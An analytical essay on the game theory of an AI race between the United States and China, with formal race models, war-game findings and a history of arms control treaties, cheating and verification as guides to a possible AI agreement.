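Restraint can also fail in a stag hunt. In the second table, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If the risk of catastrophe is 52%, just past the threshold, A needs to be over 92% sure that B will hold back, but if the risk is 90%, A needs to be only 11% sure. Monitoring is thus most valuable when rivals are moderately worried about catastrophe, because they then need very good evidence of each other's conduct.

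The example assumes that racing adds nothing to the prize. If racing brought medicines and economic growth sooner, both states might prefer a race to a pause, and there would be no dilemma, a situation game theorists call a deadlock. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts with a deadlock, in which two players earn 2 points each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both are careful. However, the risk of disaster builds up over the rounds. Once the maximum risk passes about 13%, mutual caution has the higher expected total, although careless development remains more tempting in every round.

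Some writers assume that AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma, then treat this as a fact. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each state a payoff equal to its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. It leaves catastrophe out of the formula on the grounds that defeat by a rival is immediate, while the danger from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) lies in the future. With that payoff, a state that pauses alone always loses, however dangerous the technology is.

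An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, includes the danger and still concludes that both countries will race. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first, because everyone bears the risk and only the winner gets the prize. This describes the bottom right corner of the second table well, but the article does not discuss the table's other stable outcome, in the top left. Fear of losing makes racing the best reply to a rival who races, but if the rival has verifiably stopped, racing is the best reply only when the risk is below the threshold.

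### Would the winner take all?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. In the example, this means W is 10.

CNAS lists five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and the political effects that follow from the others. Only the first three would clearly add to a state's power. Losing control of an AI system would weaken the state that built it. The political effects might too, since CNAS urges Washington to limit the disruption from AGI to keep American society from breaking down.

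Each of the three favourable routes has limits. New inventions still have to go through procurement and manufacturing before they strengthen an army. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which would be pointless if the country in second place could never catch up. In the last of the four phases CNAS considers, both countries have AGI.

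The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, makes the most detailed argument that winning an AI race would not bring a decisive military advantage. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at the first attempt, without having tested the plan in real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If he is right, nuclear weapons guarantee the loser of an AI race some share of the prize, and W is well below 10.

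His argument is stronger for AGI than for superintelligence. Many American laboratories expect AI to improve itself, which could produce an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in capabilities. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether such an AI could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it doesn't support any particular value of W, because it applies equally to anyone sure that superintelligence would win.

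Leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that a state that fears a disarming strike could attack first even if such a strike is technically impossible.

Mutual restraint might also be dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. A faster and more open race would shorten this period, while a slowdown would presumably prolong it. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being transparent, and rivals who believe AGI would give the winner a decisive advantage have strong reasons to hide their progress.

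### Three ways to lose a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would expose each country to three dangers. A rival could overtake it or the contest could lead to war, and both dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. Humans could also lose control of superintelligence, in which case neither country would win.

War could come about in several ways. Governments with less time to decide in a crisis might be tempted to automate parts of their nuclear command, and weaker states that were losing ground might be the most tempted. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. A state that saw its rival pulling ahead might attack before the lead became permanent. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington or Beijing would bomb a nuclear power's data centres over a technology that still looks like science fiction, but they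 think the odds would rise if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

Racing makes loss of control more likely because a powerful AI takes longer to build if it must also be safe, so the least careful developer may finish first. A race also shortens the time for safety research and diverts money and people from it, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to object.

Racing protects a country only against being overtaken, and it makes the other two dangers worse. If racing, but not restraint, also brought a 10% chance of a war that destroyed the prize, the thresholds above would fall. Racing would no longer be worthwhile once the risk of losing control reached 44%, down from 50%, when W is 10, or 21%, down from 29%, when W is 7.

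Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger, arguing in 2024 that the United States should race to build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan depends on China accepting American dominance without attacking first, and on Washington using its lead for safety once it has one. The second objection is stronger, because a country that believes its lead could bring a decisive advantage is the least likely to give any of it up.

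### What formal models of races find

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

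The researchers solved for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when skill ranges from 0 to 2, so that the widest possible gap in skill counts for twice as much as abandoning all precautions:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
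|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity mostly make a race more dangerous, though extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. If half a dozen companies are racing, rather than two governments, a treaty that calms relations between Washington and Beijing but doesn't stop the companies from racing would remove less of the danger than the top two rows suggest.

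Knowing how rivals are doing can make a race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival just behind it cuts corners on safety to stay ahead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that this depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that the state with the best score always wins, but the newer model includes luck. In it, states that know each other's capabilities compete less if they discover they are far apart and harder if they discover they are close. In the high-enmity case they plotted, this openness became more dangerous than secrecy when the lead a state could gain by skipping a tenth of all safety precautions gave it about a 65% chance of winning. Openness was safer in less decisive races.

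They also found that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version probably describes AI better than the simpler one, since a company that comes second does not stop training models.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases, but these are weak evidence. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that America was far behind. The researchers attribute the American build-up to this hidden information. But they also report that the United States had learned the truth by 1961, when it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and still went on to build over 1,000 by 1965. Fear of being behind therefore cannot explain most of the build-up.

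In all these models, states choose once and cannot revise their choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. At intermediate risk, both patterns are stable and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations, as in a stag hunt. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour restraint.

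Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model. A firm that can conceal its advances for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safer, but their model concerns states that have already decided to race. Information about a close rival is dangerous in that situation, although it helps states that are trying to keep an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh write about profit-seeking firms and only suggest that their results might apply to the United States and China.

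Repeated interaction usually helps states cooperate, because a state that cheats today can expect its rival to retaliate tomorrow. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) treats strategies of reciprocity as a direct path to cooperation for this reason. A decisive advantage would weaken this deterrent, since a state that expected to win for good would have little to fear from retaliation.

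Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled a moratorium on superintelligence in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two states either pause or race, and racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure the researchers chose after reviewing surveys of AI experts. In the example above, a 15% risk is far too low to deter a lone racer, because a catastrophe counts as no worse than getting nothing. The result changes in Roussel and colleagues' model because it allows a catastrophe to be much worse than that.

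Their formulas can be applied to two evenly matched states competing for a winner-takes-all prize, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each would pause if the other did but race if the other raced. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced. If the winner gains only 70% as much over the loser, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

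By the same formulas, if one state is ahead and has an 80% chance of winning, the laggard will honour a mutual pause only if a catastrophe is at least 3.1 times as bad as a safe victory is good, about double the figure for equals. A leader with a comfortable margin loses little by stopping, but its rival has more to gain from using the pause to catch up. By this reckoning, the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models should make an agreement easier to sustain. For unequal rivals, *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that the leader share other technical discoveries in return for the laggard's promise to leave one kind of technology alone.

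Two of the seven people behind the moratorium model work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This is a reason to look closely at the claim that governments are coming to see the danger as greater, though it doesn't affect the algebra. Most of the official evidence for it dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

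### What happens when people play the race

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s, includes the bluffing, confusion and deadlines that equations leave out. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

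Players usually form four teams, two for governments such as the United States and China and two for technology companies. In each turn a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as imposing sanctions or proposing a treaty, and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree" that leads to AI powerful enough to transform society. Teams accumulate soft power, military power, cyber power and money, and can keep their choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and when a team deploys its most advanced AI, a roll of the dice determines whether it is safe. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and attempts to make it much shorter have failed.

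Races developed in most games. Governments tended to back their own companies. The Chinese government and its company often worked as a team, while American companies more often acted without the US government's knowledge. In many games, a losing side launched a cyberattack or used military force at the end to stop the leader. Leaders often began negotiating when the finish was close, but talks under time pressure usually failed to produce terms both sides could accept.

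Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. In these, the facilitator told each team how easy cheating would be, given the effort put into verification, then asked it privately whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with a strong research programme cheated. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on thorough verification, though a bad dice roll could still lead to disaster.

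At least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of AI, and many players were already worried about its risks. If such people cheat, officials who know less about the danger might do no better. But the players were not risking their lives, and the rules gave each team its own conditions for victory. The researchers admit that this made the game implicitly zero-sum, so the players in effect started close to W = 10.

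The evidence is also less systematic than one might expect from 43 games, because facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of them. The findings come from the recollections of three people who also designed the game, ruled on the players' moves and co-wrote the article, so their expectations could have influenced every stage. The games are useful for showing how an agreement might break down, but not for estimating how often one would.

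### What the models leave out

Each state is made up of many players. An American president has to deal with Congress, the companies and an election every four years. The drawbacks of a pause would be felt at once, while any catastrophe it prevented might lie beyond the next election. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this could make a government act against the country's long-term interest. Officials may also disagree about the facts. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on the AI Prospects blog, notes that generals, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders within one government have different views of what is uncertain. The American estimate of W may therefore be only the estimate of the adviser who last spoke to the president.

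Leaders may also doubt that the danger is real. Rendall and colleagues expect politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who thinks r is close to zero is in a prisoner's dilemma at best, whatever the true risk is. Rendall and colleagues point out one benefit of this disbelief, which is that a government that does not take superintelligence seriously is unlikely to start a war to prevent it.

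The most basic objection is that theorists assume the payoffs. Nobody has measured W or r, and small changes in either can turn one game into the other. The political science article *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* went further, arguing that both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. It recommended modelling how states enforce agreements without an authority above them. A payoff table can show that two rivals would both gain from stopping, but not how either could make the other keep an agreement to stop.

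## Trust and how past agreements between rivals failed

No court can force a great power to keep an agreement, so a government that signs one with a rival has to count on the rival wanting to keep it, or on catching the rival if it cheats. People tend to call both of these trust, but past agreements depended on them to very different degrees.

### Trust and the chance of being caught

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, a 2005 study of the Cold War, the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as a belief about what the other side wants. Whether or not it likes the other government, a state trusts its rival if it believes the rival prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its partner's cooperation, and mistrusts it if it believes the reverse. In terms of the payoff tables above, trust means believing that the rival has the payoffs of a stag hunt, and mistrust means believing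 that it has those of a prisoner's dilemma.

E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* takes Kydd to mean that states need some trust of this kind before they can cooperate. Judging by the earlier figures, they can sometimes cooperate without it. Suppose B has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma: 5 points if both sides hold back, 8 if it races alone and 4 if both race. A has a probability p of catching B early enough to resume the race on equal terms. If B cheats, it can expect 8(1 − p) + 4p points, which is less than 5 when p exceeds 75%. A could then sign an agreement with B even if it believed that B would rather race alone than have both sides hold back.

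*Terms of trust*, a book chapter on the concept, describes two ways of dealing with a risky partner. A state can reduce the risk, or it can accept the risk and cooperate for other reasons, such as fairness. The chapter counts only the second as trust, so inspection would be a substitute for trust. Wheeler (2008) goes further and draws on the philosopher Martin Hollis to argue that trust requires a willingness to pass up one's own advantage, which a purely self-interested actor never has. That may well be true of friends, but Kydd's narrower definition is easier to apply to governments, whose preferences can be inferred from their budgets and weapons programmes.

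Detecting a violation does little good if no response follows. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in 1961 that the political and military consequences of a violation determine whether the violator gains from it. Thomas DiNanno (2026), the State Department's senior arms control official, quoted Iklé in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* when he explained why the United States had let its last nuclear treaty with Russia lapse.

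### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union did not, so they were roughly like a leader and a follower discussing a freeze. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international authority that would own or manage most of the world's dangerous nuclear activities. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the officials and scientists who drafted the original version relied on this monopoly more than on inspection, and left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviets. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no Security Council member could veto.

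Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on nuclear weapons, with measures to enforce it to follow. The order of these steps was the most important difference between the two plans. Under Baruch's plan the Americans would have kept their bombs until controls were working, while under Gromyko's they would have disarmed before anybody could check what Soviet scientists were doing. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant they could not take effect.

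Washington blamed Moscow for refusing effective control. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the Baruch Plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's papers that show he approved a Soviet proposal for inspection bodies that November. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification.

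The concession probably made no difference. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. If so, each side in 1946 correctly believed that the other wanted the bomb more than the agreement, and mistrust did not prevent a deal that both wanted. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

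### Cheating in secret

The Soviet germ-weapons programme is the worst known violation of an arms control treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, banned developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, just before signing the convention. The work eventually spread across 40 to 50 facilities, seven or eight of which could together have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving an order.

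Nobody had a right to inspect, because American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification from Britain's original draft. They also removed its ban on research. American intelligence was little help either. Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas, whose history is the subject of the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, judged that what the United States knew in the 1970s was meagre and often of doubtful value.

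The West learned much more about the programme in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, denied it to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher. In 1992 a deputy foreign minister in Boris Yeltsin's government admitted that banned activities had continued from 1946 until March of that year, AP reported. Russia promised to open its military laboratories but let the talks collapse by 1996. It later again denied that the Soviet Union had ever had an offensive programme, and according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* it says it has no such weapons today.

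American agencies may have helped to bring this about. President Nixon ended the US programme in November 1969, but a double agent working for the Americans kept telling Moscow that it continued in secret, until officials stopped the deception in mid-1971. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 book that the deception might have reinforced an existing Soviet suspicion. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging from his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, it had not affected the decision to cheat. The Soviet leadership's motive remains unknown.

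The Soviets also broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 by building a 30-storey radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed each side to put new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country might guide interceptors against incoming warheads, which the treaty was meant to prevent. The Krasnoyarsk station was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet land.

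In 1983 the United States said that a Soviet radar station violated the treaty, and Moscow replied that the station was for tracking objects in space. But in an internal note of December 1986, the Communist Party defence official Vitaly Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar did contradict the treaty. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told parliament the same thing in October 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders about the station.

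The Soviets seem to have chosen the radar's illegal site to save money, though American hardliners had seen the radar as preparation for fighting a nuclear war. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) relies on two former Soviet arms control experts, who recalled that a legal site in the far north would have had brutal weather and no infrastructure. The Soviets also objected that the United States had put a large new radar into service at Thule in Greenland, outside its own territory. This objection appears in the internal paper *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, and Shevardnadze repeated it in the speech in which he admitted the Soviet violation.

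Gorbachev gave up the radar because he wanted a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons and the station was an obstacle to it. The Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that workers began taking it down in May 1990. The station had never operated. The two countries signed the START I treaty the following year.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty collapsed because Russia violated it with the 9M729 missile. In the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Obama administration publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, which American officials later identified as the 9M729. Moscow said the missile's range was below the limit and that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could themselves fire banned cruise missiles. The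 United States left the treaty in August 2019.

Inspection rights under the INF Treaty had expired in 2001, so Russia faced no inspectors when it tested the missile. Krepon openly speculates that Russian generals had never accepted the treaty and wanted to recover what Gorbachev had conceded. DiNanno says that Russian violations put the United States at an intolerable disadvantage. By February 2026, the United States was close to deploying missiles of the range the treaty had banned.

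### Leaving openly

States have also ended agreements by giving notice rather than by cheating. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, and in 1930 they extended limits to smaller warships. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and was free of the limits at the end of 1936. It said the ratio denied it equality and security, and asked for a common ceiling instead. Britain and the United States answered that their fleets had to cover several oceans, so a common ceiling would let Japan dominate the western Pacific. The ratio had been the same for over a decade, but Japan's aims had changed, and it had seized Manchuria in 1931.

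The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, after giving the six months' notice the treaty required. President George W. Bush said the country needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but not a threat to Russia. Moscow then said it no longer considered itself bound by the START II nuclear treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Putin has since presented new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as an answer to American missile defence.

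The ABM Treaty had been in trouble long before. In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a "broad" interpretation that would have allowed testing of space-based defences, and the Senate forced it back to the narrow one. Negotiators later had to distinguish banned defences against long-range missiles from permitted defences against short-range ones, which improving technology had made harder. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) describes the talks, which began in November 1993. The Americans wanted to permit any system that they had not tested against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second, regardless of its capabilities. The Russians wanted to limit the speed of the interceptors themselves to 3 kilometres per second.

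In January 1995, with the talks deadlocked, the United States unilaterally declared that its new THAAD interceptor complied with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, reversing its 1993 assessment. Russian officials could only accuse it of "ungentlemanly behavior". Podvig thinks both countries share responsibility for the treaty's decline. The dispute is a discouraging precedent for AI. The two governments struggled to define a missile defence even after twenty years of practice, and they would have to agree on a definition of AGI without any such experience.

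The nuclear deal with Iran ended because a new American president, Donald Trump, did not want it. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium and thorough inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Trump withdrew in May 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. He objected that key limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported. Iran said the United States had broken its word, and from 2019 it exceeded the limits step by step. Iran is not a great power, but China and Russia were parties to the deal. They saw that inspections could show that a state was complying but could not stop another party from leaving.

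### How New START ended

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, including those not in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that capping unused launchers made it harder to expand quickly. The two sides also exchanged data and inspected each other's bases. In its final declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*.

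Both sides had paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation and the exchange of data, though Russia said it would stay within the limits. Washington called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in return. The United States reported finding no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

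In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits American or Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two countries' deployed arsenals could nearly double if both loaded every warhead they could onto their existing missiles and bombers, though it considers this highly unlikely.

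Each government blames the other. The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) describes the suspension as a forced response to the Biden administration's hostility and to American missile defence, which Moscow says contradicted the treaty's preamble. It adds that Putin's offer received no official reply. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023 after flouting it for years (reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). DiNanno gave further reasons, mostly unrelated to cheating: the treaty did not cover Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons or any Chinese weapons, and China was on course to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

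By DiNanno's account, the growth of China's arsenal since 2010 was enough to make a two-party treaty unacceptable, even if Russia had complied. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no negotiations on a successor treaty had begun by December, although the three presidents had agreed in November to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks.

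### Promises that the parties read differently

Governments also accuse each other of breaking assurances that fell short of a treaty.

| Assurance | The complaint | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1982: Washington said it would not raise arms sales to Taiwan above recent levels and would gradually reduce them. | Beijing: sales continued, and in 1992 Washington approved 150 F-16 fighters. | Washington: the promise depended on China seeking a peaceful settlement. |
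| 1990: Secretary of State James Baker told Gorbachev that NATO would move "not one inch" east. | Moscow: NATO has taken in new eastern members since 1999. | Washington: Baker was talking about Germany, and no treaty limited NATO's membership. |
| 1991–92: Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons. | Washington: Russia kept, modernised and expanded such forces. | Moscow: Russia has cut its stock by three-quarters since Soviet times. |
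| 1994: Russia, the United States and Britain pledged in Budapest to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up Soviet nuclear weapons. | Kyiv and Washington: Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded in 2022. | Moscow: a coup changed Ukraine's government in 2014, and the pledge covered only nuclear attack. |
| 2015: Obama and Xi said neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. | Washington: by 2018 hackers working for the Chinese state were doing so. | Beijing: China does no such thing, and the United States is the bigger hacker. |
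| 2015: Xi said China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. | Washington: China put missiles and military aircraft shelters there. | Beijing: the facilities are defensive, and American patrols are the real militarisation. |

Some of these complaints are stronger than others. In the Budapest Memorandum, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's existing borders and not to use force against it, so the claim that the memorandum ruled out only nuclear attack is wrong. But the United States and Britain did not promise to defend Ukraine, and the memorandum set no penalty for a Russian attack.

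Moscow has a weaker case when it says that NATO's enlargement broke a Western promise. US Secretary of State James Baker did use the phrase "not one inch" when he discussed NATO's eastward expansion with Gorbachev in 1990, and other Western officials said similar things that year. But the treaty that Moscow then signed on German reunification restricted foreign troops and nuclear weapons only in the former East Germany. Gorbachev later said that enlargement beyond Germany had not come up at the time, though he also thought it violated the spirit of the assurances he had received.

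The Taiwan communiqué shows how two governments can agree to the same text but interpret it differently. Reagan recorded the condition about a peaceful settlement in a private memo, which his successors published only in 2019. China never accepted it. The dispute still affects arms control. In 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear talks with Washington in response to U.S. trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan.

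The effect of the hacking pledge is uncertain. Private security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions at American companies around the time of the pledge, but the decline had begun about a year earlier, perhaps because Xi was reorganising the armed forces and the United States had started to indict Chinese officers. The later accusations are hard to judge from outside, since hackers seldom leave proof of whom they work for or what they will do with the files they take.

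DiNanno made a similar accusation about nuclear tests. He told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, despite its moratorium, and had muffled the shock to avoid detection. China denies the accusation.

### Agreements that lasted

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 has lasted more than sixty years. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and none of them has carried out such a test since. They needed no inspectors, because each could detect the flash or the fallout of an atmospheric test from a distance. They also gave up little, since both superpowers went on testing underground. Debris from some of those tests drifted across borders, which the treaty forbade, but neither superpower left the treaty over it.

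In the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies promised to stop harassing each other's ships with mock attacks and dangerous manoeuvres. Officers from both sides met every year to review complaints, largely out of public view. Collisions and near misses became rarer but did not end. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The agreement survived both that incident and the end of the Soviet Union. A captain can see at once when another ship breaks the rules, and a single breach does not threaten either country's survival.

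The INF Treaty required much more. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and were stationed outside a missile factory in each country. Some Soviet generals hated the bargain, but while the inspections lasted, neither government accused the other of keeping a secret force of banned missiles.

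### Would an AI treaty fail because rivals have cheated?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States should not sign an AI treaty. They note that Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles and that the Soviets, and later the Russians, had an extremely poor record of keeping agreements. They argue that courts and officials would make American companies obey an AI treaty, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. In their view, inspectors could not tell which companies were complying, so the treaty would restrain only the United States. They also say China wants a treaty because it is behind and intends to cheat.

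Rivals have violated past arms control agreements. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* notes that American officials counted nine cases of Soviet violation in their 1985 report alone. But a list of violations cannot show how often treaties fail, because nobody compiles the years in which ships kept their distance and no one tested a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere. A list of successes would make treaties look more reliable than they are, because governments prefer to sign agreements that restrict them little, and their good record on those is a poor guide to how they would behave under a severe limit.

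Between 1988 and 1991, Gorbachev's government destroyed 1,846 missiles in front of American inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, while it hid a vast germ-weapons programme from them in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The leader and political system were the same in both cases, so the character of communist states cannot explain the difference. Much of the difference probably arose because inspectors could visit missile bases but had no right to enter the laboratories.

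American findings on Russia fit this pattern. The Washington Times (2020) reported that in June 2020 Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, spoke of nine Russian compliance failures and one positive finding. The positive finding concerned New START, the treaty with regular inspections and data exchanges. It is hard to reconcile with Rubio's later claim that Russia had flouted the treaty for years before 2023.

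Treaties with strong inspection may have succeeded partly because the parties already meant to keep them, since a state that plans to cheat has good reason to refuse inspectors. Demanding inspection would still be useful in that case, because the other side's answer would reveal something about its intentions. But a state that forgoes inspection does not necessarily plan to cheat. American negotiators also agreed to drop on-site checks from the Biological Weapons Convention, when the United States had already destroyed its stockpile or was destroying it.

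Inspection was not always necessary either. American officials learned about the Krasnoyarsk radar without a right to visit it, and the test ban has held without inspectors. In all the durable agreements, each side could see whether the other was complying. Dodge and Hochberg say this is impossible for AI, because the same model has both harmless and hostile uses. (They disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the part of their article that contains this claim.) But Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI itself could help monitor agreements. The germ-weapons convention would be the closest precedent for a limit on how people use a model, while a limit on very large data centres would be more like a ban on radars.

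Dodge and Hochberg's example of Versailles shows a different weakness. By their own account, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the will to act, so better inspection would not have helped. The victors had also imposed the treaty on a defeated Germany, which had no reason to prefer it to rearmament. A government that feared losing control of AI, however, might want a limit for its own sake.

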